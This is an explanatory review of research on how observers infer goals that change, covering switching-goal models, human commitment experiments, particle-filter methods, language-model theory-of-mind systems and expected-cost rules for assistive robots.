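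The fitted parameters show the same trade-off as β and γ, since leaving something out of a model tends to raise the fitted noise. In the block puzzle, the full model assumed that 5% of actions were unintended. With either mistaken goals or planning mistakes removed, the best-fitting figure was 20%. In the gem puzzle, the softmax model fitted best at the lowest determinism the researchers tried, 0.125. An agent with that setting would take the right step in the corridor 38% of the time, compared with 33% by chance.

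At the end of the experiment, Alanqary and colleagues asked participants whether the agent had made a mistake in the last two paths they had seen. Nobody reported a mistake when there was none. When there was one, 81% noticed it in the gem puzzle and 70% in the block puzzle, though people correctly identified unintended actions there only 20% of the time. People can evidently allow for a mistake without being able to say what it was. The researchers paid participants according to how much probability they gave to the true goal. This implied there was only one goal, so the study couldn't show whether people would have preferred to explain the agent's behavior by a change of goal.

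### Confusing a goal or switching to it

Alanqary and colleagues' rule for mistaken goals is a kind of switching-goal model. While the agent is confused, it plans for the wrong goal exactly as if it had adopted that goal. Unlike an agent that really switches goals, the confused agent can only move to a similar goal, and from there it can only return to its original one.

Sometimes an agent's path hardly helps to tell a new goal from a mistake. Suppose that "pear" and "reap" are both on a list of five possible words, and that an agent builds "pear", then "reap", then "pear" again. If the agent switches goals with probability 0.1 and all four alternatives are equally likely, the probability of switching to "reap" and back is 0.025 × 0.025, or about 6 in 10,000. If it instead confuses the order of its goal's letters with probability 0.1 and all 23 other orders are equally likely, the probability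 of this confusion and its correction is 0.1 × 1/23 × 0.1, or about 4 in 10,000.

A new goal is easier to tell from noise or a mistake when the agent does something that only one of these explanations allows. An agent that builds "paer" is probably confused, because "paer" isn't a word and so is unlikely to be its goal. An agent has probably changed its mind if it gives up "pear" for a word with none of the same letters, or if it goes from "pear" to "reap" and then to a third word. But if it builds "reap" and leaves, it may have changed its mind or may have misspelled "pear" without noticing. To find out, one would have to ask it, or point out the spelling and see what it does.

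The fitted confusion rate was 0.2 per step, the highest value the researchers tried. At that rate, the agent has a misspelling in mind 46% of the time after five steps. This affects its behavior less than it might seem to, because the agent consults its goal only when it makes a new plan, so a confusion that comes and goes between plans has no effect. But as with the high γ in the 2009 retrospective experiment, it would be unwise to treat the rate as what people believe about how often others forget what they are doing.

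### A changeable goal or a fallible planner

An observer can explain a purposeful reversal either by letting the goal change and keeping the planning simple, as the switching-goal model does, or by keeping the goal fixed and letting the planner make mistakes. Both explanations often lead to the same conclusion about what the agent wants now, but they differ on what it wanted before. If an agent sets out for the yellow gem, changes its mind and turns back for the blue one, an observer who assumes a fixed goal and a fallible planner will usually infer correctly that the agent now wants the blue gem, but will also infer that the agent wanted it all along.

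Letting the goal change doesn't explain why an agent would lock itself out by mistake. In the switching-goal model, the agent knows which doors it can open, so it would never use its last key in a way that put the red gem out of reach if it still wanted that gem. An observer using this model would have to infer that the agent no longer wanted the red gem, but people infer that it still does.

However badly the agent plans, a fixed goal can't explain why people's answers in the 2009 retrospective experiment varied from point to point. Bad planning could explain the online ratings about as well as a change of goal does, since an alien that goes round the wall and then turns towards B may have overlooked the gap.

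As of late 2026, no published study appears to have compared the two approaches on the same human judgments. The 2009 experiments did not test a model with a fallible planner, and Alanqary and colleagues compared their model only with models in which the goal never changes. A simple first step would be to run the replanning model on the maze paths, which people have already rated.

Recent work has mostly modeled either changing goals or planning mistakes. Sheng and colleagues (2026) let goals change, infer a separate set of rewards for each, and show that this divides into independent problems that a computer can solve exactly. Their method is good at finding when an animal or a robot switched goals, but it does not explicitly model bad planning. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) infers what a person demonstrating a task to a robot was trying to do, and allows for poor choices in both the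 order of the steps and the exact movements. It represents the person's intention as a short computer program, which can include a series of subgoals, but following a planned series of subgoals is not a change of mind.

*AutoToM* (2025) might be able to use either approach, because it proposes a model of the agent for each question and revises the model as needed. But its tests use general benchmarks for reasoning about other minds, which don't specifically measure whether it can tell a mistake from a change of goal.

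Alanqary and colleagues' model comes closest to combining goal switches with mistakes, and would need only a small change to do so. Its rule for goals could let the agent switch to any other goal and keep it, while the rules for plans and actions stayed the same. Finding data to fit the model would be harder, because it takes more evidence to distinguish among more possible explanations for a reversal. A useful experiment would be to show people a reversal in the gem puzzle and ask what the agent wants now, what it wanted before it turned, and whether it had made a mistake.

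## How often goals change, and why agents stick to them

Using the same switch probability γ at every move amounts to an assumption about how long goals last. A goal lasts exactly n moves if the agent keeps it n − 1 times and then drops it:

P(goal lasts n moves) = (1 − γ)ⁿ⁻¹ × γ

Goal durations follow a geometric distribution. When γ is 0.1, goals last ten moves on average, but the most common duration is one move, and about half last seven moves or fewer.

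Few errands work like this. A walk to a letterbox takes about as long as the distance requires, and the goal usually ends on arrival. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, provide a way to represent such durations. Their subject is streams of data whose source changes abruptly, and applying their method to goals is an extension that they do not make themselves. They replace the constant rate with a hazard function, which gives the chance of a change after τ steps if none has happened before:

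H(τ) = P(lasts exactly τ moves) / P(lasts at least τ moves)

The geometric distribution makes H the same for every τ. If goals instead last 8, 9, 10, 11 or 12 moves with equal probability, the average is still ten, but the hazard is zero for the first seven moves and then rises through 1/5, 1/4, 1/3 and 1/2 to 1. Suppose an agent has two possible goals and moves away from its current one 20% of the time. If it adopted goal A three moves ago and now steps towards B, that step must be a mistake. If it adopted A ten moves ago and takes the same step, there is a 67% probability that it now wants B. With a constant γ of 0.1, the probability is 31% in both cases.

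The observer therefore has to track how long the current goal has lasted, which Adams and MacKay call the run length. At each step the run length either grows by one or resets to zero, so their method keeps a probability for every possible length. For goals, the observer would need a probability for every combination of goal and run length.

It also matters whether the observer saw the goal begin, as when watching a neighbour leave the house, or started watching later, as when noticing a stranger halfway down the street. In the second case, Adams and MacKay spread the initial probability over all the run lengths that could still be in progress. If goals last 8 to 12 moves, the chance that the stranger's goal changes at the next move is then exactly 1 in 10, the same as with a constant rate. So a constant rate is a good first guess about a stranger, but it becomes a worse one as the observer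 learns when the present goal began.

Elapsed time is only a rough proxy for the events that end a goal, such as arriving, meeting an obstacle or getting a better offer. People often don't take a better offer when one appears, even though a rational agent might be expected to.

### Keeping a goal that has become the worse one

Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Intention beyond desire*, had participants steer a hungry figure across a 15-by-15 grid to either of two restaurants. The restaurants were equally desirable and equally far away, and the instructions were to reach one in as few steps as possible. At every step, random drift had a 10% chance of pushing the figure into a neighbouring square.

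On the tenth and last trial, the program deliberately caused a drift as soon as a participant took a step that brought the figure nearer to one restaurant and farther from the other. It pushed the figure the opposite way, leaving the chosen restaurant about two steps farther away than the other. Of the 50 participants, 35 still went to the restaurant they had first chosen. A simulated agent that maximised its reward, with some random noise, never did so in 50 runs. In the earlier trials, a few of the random drifts left the two restaurants equally far away. People then kept to their first choice in 30 of 41 cases, while the simulated agent did so half the time.

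Participants were more likely to persist if they had taken longer to show where they were going. Each extra step before that point raised the odds of persisting by about 22%. Cheng and colleagues take this as a sign that commitment grows with deliberation. But people who showed their choice later also had fewer steps left in which to change it, so progress towards the destination may account for some of the effect.

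People can favour a destination before they set off for it. In another experiment, 20 people collected dots from a screen that always showed two. When they collected one, the other stayed where it was and a new one appeared. At equal distances, the odds of choosing the older dot were about 1.3 to 1, and people set off towards it sooner, after 353 milliseconds rather than 405. They chose the older dot in 17% of trials when it was five steps farther away than the new one, but chose the new dot in only 4% when it was five steps farther away. On the fitted curve, being older made up for slightly less than one extra step. This preference was much weaker than in the restaurant game, where most people accepted two extra steps for a goal they had already begun to pursue.

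People also gave up chances to change their minds. Cheng and colleagues built crossroads with two equally short routes, one leading to a single restaurant and the other keeping both within reach. The simulated agent had no preference between the routes. Participants who reached the crossroads after four steps took the route to a single restaurant 86% of the time, and 64% of the time in an online repetition with 31 people. When the crossroads was at the start, only 34% of the online choices were for that route, so people at first preferred to keep both options. These preferences disappeared when the researchers moved the restaurants so that both routes kept both within reach, which makes it unlikely that people just liked the shape of one route.

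This behaviour makes inverse planning easier. When the researchers applied inverse planning to the paths, it identified people's destinations several steps earlier than the simulated agent's.

Cheng and colleagues suggest that commitment has two benefits. It saves a person the effort of making a new plan, and it makes them easier to predict, both for other people and for their own future planning. They acknowledge that saving effort cannot explain everything, because replanning on an open grid takes very little thought. They cite work by Chu and Schulz in which adults and children aged 4 to 6 made choices as simple as which of two kittens to help, and still tended to keep to their choice after it became the harder one. In the restaurant game, some participants may also not have noticed that the other restaurant was now closer.

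### Commitment in company

In *Spontaneous coordination with self-commitment*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues repeated the deliberate drift with 50 people in each of four situations.

| Situation | Kept the original goal |
|---|---|
| Alone in a private room | 56% |
| Someone else in the room, reading a book | 86% |
| Playing beside an AI player they believed was human | 88% |
| Playing beside another person | 92% |

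The person reading sat behind the participant and was told not to watch, so the mere presence of someone else was enough. Cheng and colleagues think people treat abandoning a goal in public as a small breach of a social norm, though they did not test this explanation directly.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Only 56% of people persisted when alone, well below the 70% found in a nearly identical experiment in 2023. Combining the two groups gives 63 out of 100, which is still clearly lower than all three figures for people in company. But the researchers ran the four situations as separate experiments, so differences between the groups of participants may have contributed to the difference.

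Other players also affected which goals people chose. The instructions explained that two players could go to the same place without penalty, yet people chose a different destination from the AI player in 70% of trials, and pairs of people chose different destinations in 66%. People mostly gave way to whoever had shown an intention first. When one player had clearly moved first, people kept to their own initial choice about 97% of the time. That fell to 77% when they and the AI player headed for the same place at the same moment. A constant γ does not account for this rise in the chance of a switch.

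### What a switch means when people are committed

Suppose someone is walking to a restaurant when a small push leaves them closer to a different one, and they head there instead. If people always took the best option, the push would be enough to explain the switch. But if people usually stick to their goals, an observer has more reason to suspect another cause, such as the person learning that the first restaurant is closed.

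For illustration, say that there is a 10% chance of such a discovery, and that it would make the person turn 95% of the time. Without one, a reward-maximiser always turns after the push. People turned in 30% of cases when they were alone in 2023, and in 8% when they played beside another person. Bayes' rule then gives these results:

| What the observer expects without a discovery | Probability of a discovery, given the turn |
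|---|---|
| Always turns (reward-maximiser) | 10% |
| Turns 30% of the time (alone) | 26% |
| Turns 8% of the time (beside another player) | 57% |

Because people commit to goals, persistence is good evidence of what someone decided earlier, but weaker evidence of what they would choose if they were starting now. When someone carries on to the farther restaurant, an observer who expects people to maximise reward will conclude that the person likes it enough more to justify the two extra steps. An observer who knows about commitment can't conclude this, because most of these participants persisted without any stated reason to prefer one restaurant.

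The restaurant game also suggests roughly how often people change goals when little has happened to make them. In the first nine trials of the 2023 experiment, participants finished at the destination they had first headed for 96% of the time. A trip took about ten steps. If participants typically had five left after showing their choice, they changed goals at less than 1% of those steps. In Baker and colleagues' maze experiment, the γ fitted to the online ratings implied changes at 17% of moves, roughly twenty times the rate. The two tasks differ in many ways, but the gap is another reason not to treat the fitted γ as an accurate measure of how often people change goals.

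### Learning the rate

An observer can estimate the switch rate from experience. If goal changes were visible, the observer could just count them. Suppose the observer starts with an estimate of 10% and gives it the same weight as having seen one switch in ten opportunities. After two switches in a further hundred opportunities, the new estimate is (1 + 2)/(10 + 100), or about 2.7%.

The observer usually sees only the moves, and has to estimate the number of switches from their probabilities. In the earlier example, with four moves towards A and two towards B, inference in hindsight gives each of the five possible switching points a probability. The largest is 47%, between the fourth and fifth moves, and all five add up to 0.79 expected switches. The estimate of γ then rises from 10% to (1 + 0.79)/(10 + 5), or about 12%. The observer can recalculate the probabilities with the new rate and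 repeat until the estimate settles, though one short path changes it very little.

The same approach could estimate a separate rate for each situation, for example by counting the moves that follow a phone call separately, but each rate would then be based on fewer observations. Adams and MacKay choose the rate in advance instead of learning it. In all three of their demonstrations, on oil well measurements, share prices and the dates of mining disasters, they assume a constant rate, such as one change per 250 measurements.

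People learn rates of change, but their estimates are biased. In Glaze and colleagues' triangle task, people behaved as though low rates were higher than they were and high rates lower. When the true rate rose by 10 percentage points, the rate fitted to a typical participant's choices rose by only 4, or by about 5.6 in blocks that began with feedback on the right answers. In a second task, 13 people watched moving dots that reversed direction on average either once every ten seconds or twice a second. The rates fitted to their answers were about 0.37 and 1.13 reversals a second, while the true rates were 0.1 and 2.

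If people made the same error about goals, they would overestimate how often a committed agent changes its mind, which would help explain the high γ in the maze experiment. This is a conjecture, because no one in these tasks had to infer a goal.

### Mistaking noise for change

An observer learning how often an agent changes goals must also learn how often it makes mistakes, since both produce unexpected moves. *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity and volatility* (Piray and Daw, 2021) analyses a similar problem, in which a learner tries to track a hidden quantity, such as the average reward that follows a signal. Volatility is how much the quantity itself changes, and stochasticity is the noise in each observation. Like the studies of change points, the theory concerns changing environments, and applying it to goals is an inference made here.

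When a new observation arrives, the learner moves its estimate part of the way towards it. The best fraction is

learning rate = (w + v) / (w + v + s)

where w is the learner's present uncertainty, v is the volatility and s is the stochasticity. If all three are 1, the learner moves two thirds of the way. Raising v to 4 increases this to 83%, because the old estimate is more likely to be out of date. Raising s to 4 instead reduces it to 33%, because a single observation says less.

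Volatility and noise both make observations more variable, so a learner can't distinguish them by the amount of variation alone. But volatility makes successive observations more alike, because a change persists, while noise makes them less alike. The same clue helps to separate γ from β.

In their simulations, a learner that treated noise as small and constant inferred more volatility when the noise increased, so it raised its learning rate when it should have lowered it. A learner that could not detect volatility made the reverse mistake. Similarly, an observer who assumes that agents never slip would mistake slips for changes of goal. Suppose an agent with a fixed goal moves the wrong way 20% of the time. It will reverse direction at 32% of its moves, since each slip usually produces one reversal away from the goal and another back. The observer would conclude that the agent changes its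 goal about every three moves.

Piray and Daw use their model to reconcile two findings about animals. Rats that had learned to expect a moderate shock after a tone adapted faster to a stronger shock if a few shocks were omitted first. Yet animals rewarded on only half of trials took longer to stop expecting a reward than animals rewarded on every trial. In the model, an abrupt break in a steady pattern suggests change, while irregularity from the beginning suggests noise. An observer inferring goals could reason the same way, treating a sudden turn as stronger evidence of a new goal in someone who has walked straight for fifty steps than in someone who has wandered from the start.

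People may be better at detecting change than noise. *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty* reports that participants learned faster when volatility was higher, but that noise had no overall effect on their learning rates. When volatility was low, more noise made them learn faster, as it did for Piray and Daw's noise-blind learner.

### Animals whose motives change

Short maze paths contain too few switches to show whether the switching rate is constant, but long records of animal behaviour contain many more. Researchers have repeatedly used a record of ten thirsty mice exploring a labyrinth of 127 connected points for seven hours in the dark. One end point supplied water, but at most once every 90 seconds, so a mouse that had just drunk had good reason to go elsewhere.

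To analyse such records, researchers use inverse reinforcement learning and allow the inferred rewards to change. Sheng and colleagues describe a 2022 version by Ashwood and colleagues in which the animal's reward is a mixture of several maps of attractive places, and the proportions drift smoothly. Other methods divide the record into stretches with separate rewards. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning For Interpretable Behavior Representation* concludes from several sets of animal data that sudden steps describe changes of intention better than smooth drift does. This supports the switching-goal model's assumption that one goal replaces another, but not its assumption that switches occur at a constant rate. Like the model, though, the method ignores how long an intention has lasted.

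In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025) let both the rewards and the animal's choices depend on what it has done before. They report that their method outperforms models without this dependence, in tests on both simulated and real animals. Sheng and colleagues' method does better still on the mice, with an average log-likelihood of −0.65 on data held back for testing, compared with −0.73 for Ke and colleagues' method. If these are natural logarithms for single moves, the methods gave the mice's actual moves typical probabilities of 52% and 48%.

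In Sheng and colleagues' model, the probability of each goal at a given step is

P(goal k | history, action) ∝ fₖ(history) × P(action | state, goal k)

Their neural network supplies fₖ, which replaces the constant-rate prediction in the switching-goal model. In the fit with three possible goals, the mice alternated between seeking water, returning home and exploring, and the switches tended to coincide with visits to the water or the entrance. The network reads the record in order, so once the model has been fitted, later moves do not revise the probability of an earlier goal, unlike in retrospective inference.

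These results favour models with memory, but they do not isolate the effect of the switch rate. On the mice, Sheng and colleagues compared two methods that both use history. In Ke and colleagues' method, history can improve the predictions by changing what the animal finds rewarding, even if it doesn't affect when the animal switches. The most direct comparison comes from Sheng and colleagues' simulation of the agent that meets barriers, where a method with memoryless switching predicted moves almost as well as theirs but recovered the rewards less accurately once the agent had given up. A model with a constant switch rate can therefore be good enough for predicting the next move even when it misrepresents why goals change.

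A fair test on the mice would keep the rewards the same and compare three versions of the switching rule: a constant rate, a rate that depends on time since the last switch, and one that depends on events such as drinking. The researchers would also have to decide what counts as a new goal. When Sheng and colleagues applied their method to people operating a robot arm by remote control, it divided the movements into approaching, grasping, carrying and idling, but the first three look more like stages of one plan than changes of goal.

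### Switches with a visible cause

In some settings, an observer can see what makes people change goals. Ong, Quieta and Basura (2020), in *Intention Inference in a Dynamic Multi-Goal Environment*, built a simulated hospital in which human players controlled a nurse, who might abandon one task for another at any moment to deal with an emergency. Their model tracks the probability of each possible intention and uses these probabilities to predict where the nurse will go, which a robot sharing the corridor would need to know. Ong and colleagues report that the model was excellent at inferring both intentions and paths, but their short published account gives no figures and doesn't compare the model with one that assumes a constant switch rate.

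An observer who sees the cause of a goal change can recognise the change sooner. Suppose a nurse is definitely on the way to the pharmacy, normally changes goals at 1% of steps, and steps away from the current goal 20% of the time. One step towards a ward gives only a 4% probability that the nurse now wants to go there. If an alarm has just sounded in that ward, and nurses respond to alarms 80% of the time, the same step gives a probability of 94%. With a constant γ, the observer would have to choose between reacting too slowly to emergencies and reading too much into stray steps on an ordinary day.

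## Inference when the possible goals are many or unknown

The nurse in the last example could only be heading for the pharmacy or the ward. A nurse in a real hospital could be doing any of hundreds of tasks, and an observer can't list them all in advance.

The recursion for changing goals needs the probability of each action under every possible goal, so the observer needs a plan for every goal. In a maze with three goals, the observer can work out the plans once and reuse them. Bigger problems have too many situations to plan for in advance, so the observer has to extend every plan as the agent moves. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang et al., 2024) gives the total search as G × B × T, where G is the number of goals, B the amount of search for each plan at each step, and T the number of steps. The paper's puzzle has only 9 to 11 lettered blocks, but these can spell between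 150 and 800 English words, each of which is a possible goal. With 800 words, 100 units of search per plan at each step, and 12 actions, the observer needs 960,000 units of search to follow an agent building one short tower.

Allowing for switches adds little to this. If all the alternatives are equally likely, the sum over old goals reduces to

P(goal i before the next move) = (1 − γ) × f(i) + γ × (1 − f(i))/(k − 1)

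where f(i) is the present probability of goal i and k is the number of goals. The planning is what takes the time. And no amount of computing helps if the agent's new goal isn't on the list, because its probability stays at zero whatever the agent does.

### Keeping a few weighted guesses

Sequential Monte Carlo, also known as particle filtering, replaces the full list with a small set of guesses, or particles. It works like this:

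1. Draw N guesses from the prior and give them equal weights.
2. Before each action, let each guess change in whatever way the model allows. In a fixed-goal model, leave it alone.
3. After the action, multiply each guess's weight by the probability of that action under the guess, then rescale the weights to add up to 1.
4. If a few guesses now hold most of the weight, resample: draw N guesses from the old set, each with a probability equal to its weight, and make the weights equal again. Good guesses get copied and bad ones disappear.
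5. Refresh the set by altering some of the copies or adding new guesses.

The probability of a goal is the total weight of the guesses that include it. The observer needs plans only for the goals in the current set of guesses, however many other goals are possible.

A common test for when to resample is the effective sample size, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights. Four guesses with equal weights have an effective size of 4. If one has a weight of 0.85 and the others 0.05 each, the effective size is about 1.4, and the observer uses most of the computation on guesses that hardly affect the result.

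### How the new goal gets lost

Resampling can remove every guess of a goal that the agent later switches to. The earlier agent moves towards its current goal with probability 0.8 and towards the other with probability 0.2. Suppose the observer starts with five guesses of A and five of B, never changes them, and resamples after four moves towards A. By then the guesses of B have a total weight of 1/257, so there is a 96% chance that all ten new guesses are A.

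Now the agent switches to B. Each move towards B multiplies all ten weights by 0.2, and rescaling restores them, so the observer still gives A a probability of 1 after a thousand such moves. Even an exact fixed-goal observer would do better, because it would favour B from the fifth move towards B.

Letting the guesses switch, as in step 2, fixes the method. With γ = 0.1, on average one guess in ten changes from A to B before each move. If one guess changes just before the first move towards B, that move raises the probability of B to 31%, and resampling makes about three copies of that guess. After the second move, the probability of B should be about 68%, fairly close to the 73% that the exact recursion gives.

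If guesses switch at random among 500 possible goals, the chance that any of the ten guesses lands on the agent's new goal is about 0.2% per move, so the observer would wait 500 moves on average. Basing the new guesses on the agent's latest action works better. If each of these guesses is right only one time in five, ten of them will include the right goal 89% of the time.

Suggested guesses need a correction, because otherwise a goal would gain probability merely by coming easily to mind. In a fixed-goal model the weight of a new guess is

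weight = P(goal) × P(all actions so far | goal) / Q(goal | latest state and action)

where Q is the probability of suggesting that goal.

### Guessing words from half-built towers

Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues used this method to model how people come up with possible goals, adding suggestions to the particle filter from the 2020 replanning model. Their task was Block Words, the lettered-block puzzle that Alanqary and colleagues used, but without the short list of possible words. Participants heard only that the agent might be spelling any English word of 3 to 8 letters.

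The model suggests possible goals based on the subgoals an agent has completed. Someone who sees a friend boil a kettle will think of tea, and someone who sees "ink" in a tower of blocks will think of "pink". The model completes partial words using letter statistics, which is fast but doesn't account for planning. If the agent then puts a T on top of the P, letter statistics still favour "pink", although an agent spelling "pink" would be unlikely to cover the block it needed next. Inverse planning then gives "pink" a low weight, and resampling usually removes it.

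The researchers recruited 100 adults in the United States, each of whom saw 8 of 16 towers. Participants could add or delete guesses whenever the animation paused. To compare people with the models, the researchers assigned a probability of 1/n to each of a person's n current guesses. They excluded 36 of the 800 sets of responses because the participant never updated the guesses, and 139 because the participant only added guesses.

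The table compares the methods. Similarity is the overlap between two sets of probabilities divided by their combined extent, so identical sets score 1.

| Method | Similarity to people's guesses | Probability given to the true word | Seconds per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (one half against the other) | 0.44 | 0.14 | – |
| Exact inference over all words | 0.31 | 0.15 | 7.3 |
| Suggestions and inverse planning, 2 guesses | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
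| Suggestions and inverse planning, 20 guesses | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.44 |
| Suggestions alone, 20 guesses | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.001 |

The combined method matches people's responses most closely, using only two guesses at a time. But its advantage is small, and the researchers chose the number of guesses and the way of suggesting them by how well they matched these same responses. The evidence that the method saves time is much stronger.

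The clearest evidence that people use planning as well as word completion comes from towers where some completions made no sense given the earlier actions. On these towers, the two-guess model had a similarity of 0.39, compared with 0.31 for exact inference and 0.33 for suggestions alone. People also gave the true word a higher probability (0.18) than suggestions alone did at any number of guesses (0.13 to 0.16).

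Other towers were garden paths, in which the first few actions suggested a word that the agent wasn't building. In one, the agent was spelling "mother" but at first seemed to be making "atom" or "custom". People held on to those words even after later actions had made them less likely, and the two-guess model made the same error. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that the model mostly avoids this error when it has more guesses, because it generates new words at every step. People may refresh their guesses less often. Most people also didn't think of "chump" until the agent's last action, while exact inference, which included the word from the start, gave it a noticeable probability two actions earlier.

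The agent was spelling "mother" throughout, and the moves that suggested "atom" were preparation for it. An observer who allowed for changes of goal could easily misread such garden paths and conclude that the agent had wanted "atom" and then "mother".

### Letting the builder change its word

The model draws the agent's word once, at the start, and never changes it. Suppose an agent stacks most of "pink", gives up and begins "team". The method would soon suggest "team", but it would then score that guess against every action from the start, including the ones that built "pink". New suggestions can therefore bring a lost goal back into the set, but actions from before the switch still count against it. In the two-goal example, after two moves towards B, B would return with the 6% probability that the fixed-goal model gives it.

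To track switches, the model would need a rule for how one word follows another. The redrawing rule from the 2009 experiments suits an open list, because it doesn't depend on how many goals there are. Before each action, the agent would draw a new word from the prior with probability γ. The score of a new guess must then allow for the agent having adopted it at any step s up to the present step t:

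score(new word) = Σₛ P(actions before s) × γP(new word) × (1 − γ)ᵗ⁻ˢ × P(actions from s to t | new word)

One more term covers the case where the agent wanted this word from the start. The observer still has to divide the score by Q, and should start the plan for the new word from the blocks as they stood at step s. These additions are small, since the method already goes back over the earlier actions whenever it scores a new guess. They would also let a word suggested late immediately get a weight comparable to those of earlier guesses. If the observer scored it on the latest action alone, its weight would be so low that resampling would nearly always remove it.

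A long list of possible goals makes any observer slower to recognise a switch, even with exact inference. Suppose there are 500 equally likely words, γ is 0.1 and each action is four times as probable under the new word as under the old. The new word then becomes more probable than the old one after about six actions, compared with two when there were only two goals.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention the simpler option of letting the model forget old observations, as people may do. This would also stop the computation needed to score new guesses from growing with the length of the history. But someone has to choose how fast the model forgets, and Yin and colleagues give this as a reason for modelling the switches instead. Their tracker needs a switching rate, but one can at least estimate that by watching agents. No tower in the Block Words experiment contained a real change of word, so its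 results can't show whether forgetting or modelling switches is closer to what people do.

### Changing the model only when surprised

An observer can save even more effort by keeping one simple model of the agent until it fails. Pöppel and Kopp (2018), in *Satisficing Models of Bayesian Theory of Mind*, tested this approach on the movements of 122 people who steered a figure through online mazes. Each participant got two mazes of each of three kinds. In the first kind, participants saw the whole layout and their one exit. In the second, they saw four exits but had to get each into view to learn its colour. In the third, they saw their exit but only three squares of the maze around them.

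The observer starts by assuming that the agent knows everything, and adds up its surprise at each action:

surprise = −log P(action)

When the total surprise passes 20, the observer compares three simple models that differ in what they assume the agent knows, and adopts the one with the lowest total surprise. It then raises the threshold by half so that it doesn't keep switching back and forth between models.

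This observer had a lower average surprise per maze (34.2) than a full model that always considered every kind of ignorance (43.7). It took about 26 times as long per action as the simplest model, while the full model took 553 times as long. It also did better than models built for a particular condition, partly because some people who couldn't see the way took the best route by luck, so the simplest model fitted them.

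Pöppel and Kopp's method changes only its assumptions about what the agent knows, and each agent keeps exactly one goal throughout. Detecting a new goal would also require changing the trigger, because its total includes ordinary actions. With natural logarithms, an agent whose every step had a predicted probability of 0.7 would pass the threshold after about 56 steps. A model that has fitted well for a long time also keeps its advantage after it stops fitting. In one maze, a participant turned away from the first exit at the 34th action, which made no sense for someone who knew where the right exit was, but the observer didn't find the right model until after the 64th.

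Counting only recent surprise would avoid both problems. In the two-goal example, a move towards the current goal has a surprise of 0.22 and a move away from it 1.61. An observer who looked for new goals whenever the total surprise of the last two moves exceeded 3 would ignore a single slip but react to two consecutive moves away from the current goal. Most of the time, the observer would need a plan for only one goal. However, there would be false alarms, since an agent that never changes its goal makes two slips in a row 4% of the time. The observer would also have no graded probabilities to limit the effect of such a mistake.

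### Hypotheses from language models

Letter statistics can suggest possible words, but hypotheses about everyday goals, such as why someone walks into a kitchen, have to come from another source. Since 2025, several research groups have used language models to supply hypotheses about people described in text or shown in pictures. Most of their systems still assume that the person's goal doesn't change.

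In *AutoToM*, whose first version appeared in February 2025, a language model proposes a few possible beliefs and goals and estimates the probabilities used in Bayes' rule. The system has a rule for how beliefs change from one step to the next but none for goals, which only have a prior. It starts with the agent's latest action and adds variables or earlier actions only if the answer is too uncertain. In one example, a man has searched a stove and four cabinets and is about to open the microwave. The last of 23 steps is enough to infer that he thinks the salmon is in the microwave.

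This method has an unintended effect when the agent changes goals. With the settings in that example and two possible answers, the system stops once one of them reaches about 67%. In the two-goal example, a single move towards B would give B 80%, so the system would stop without using the moves towards A. It would react to a switch as fast as the last-move heuristic, and a slip would mislead it just as easily.

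Across five benchmarks, the first version answered 81% of questions correctly, compared with 63% for GPT-4o, the language model it ran on. On questions about goals in one household benchmark, it answered 62% correctly and GPT-4o answered 32%. The version published at the NeurIPS conference later in 2025 also reports better results than large reasoning models from that year.

Two other systems more clearly treat the goal as fixed. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) uses a language model to estimate how likely each action is, and chooses the hypothesis with the highest likelihood over the whole history. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) asks a language model for hypotheses once, at the start, and afterwards only reweights them. If an agent took up a goal that wasn't among them, the system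 could not add it.

A language model can also write the model of the agent and leave the inference to an ordinary inverse planning program. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) tested such a system on five versions of the puzzle with doors, keys and gems, with 20 participants recruited for each. The system's judgments correlated with people's at 0.74 to 0.79, about as well as one half of the participants agreed with the other. The correlations for OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, ranged from 0.52 to 0.81 and were lowest when the instructions allowed agents to reuse keys. When the researchers kept the written model but had the language model also do the inference, the correlations fell to between −0.11 and 0.57.

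The system's mathematics allows goals to change, because it includes a general rule for updating the agent's whole mental state. But Ying and colleagues describe updates only for beliefs, and the system uses the agent's starting goal to answer questions about its goal. Adding a switching rule looks like a small change, since the inference program already tracks the whole sequence of mental states.

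The clearest exception from 2025 is *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models*, by Kim, Sclar and colleagues. Its method keeps four hypotheses in ordinary language, and at every step the language model rewrites each one in light of what has happened. For example, a hypothesis that someone is looking for a book can become one that they are now looking for their keys. The language model then rates how likely the latest action is under each hypothesis, on a six-point scale from below 10% to around 90%. If the ratings are too uneven, the method resamples.

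This method resembles the particle filter described above, but it has no γ. How readily a hypothesis changes depends on the language model, and nobody has compared this with how often people change goals. The weights also depend only on the latest action, so earlier actions affect the inference only through past resampling and whatever the language model takes from the story when it rewrites a hypothesis. If the hypotheses become too similar, the method paraphrases them, which varies the wording but wouldn't bring back a goal that all four had dropped.

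Kim and colleagues report better overall results on four benchmarks, but on the household benchmark, adding the traced hypotheses lowered accuracy on goal questions for all four language models they tried, from 40% to 38% for GPT-4o and from 43% to 28% for Llama 3.3. When the models also reasoned step by step, three of the four did better than they had with neither technique. The published example traces where a man believes an object is, and the method may be better suited to beliefs than to goals.

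*Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) uses a language model inside a particle filter for a robot that shares control with a person. The language model proposes new goals based on those already completed or rejected.

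## When an assistant should continue, ask or switch

Inverse planning can give a robot that shares control with a person a probability for each of the person's possible goals, but the robot needs a separate rule for deciding how to act. The best action depends on how bad a mistake would be as well as how likely it is. If there is a 62% chance that someone is still heading for the kitchen, a robot might reasonably open the kitchen door for them, but it shouldn't lock all the others.

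### The expected-cost rule

The standard rule is to work out the expected cost of everything the assistant could do, and choose the lowest:

expected cost(action) = Σ P(goal | evidence) × C(action, goal)

The sum runs over the possible goals, and C is the cost of the action if the user has that goal. Asking a question counts as an action, and so does waiting.

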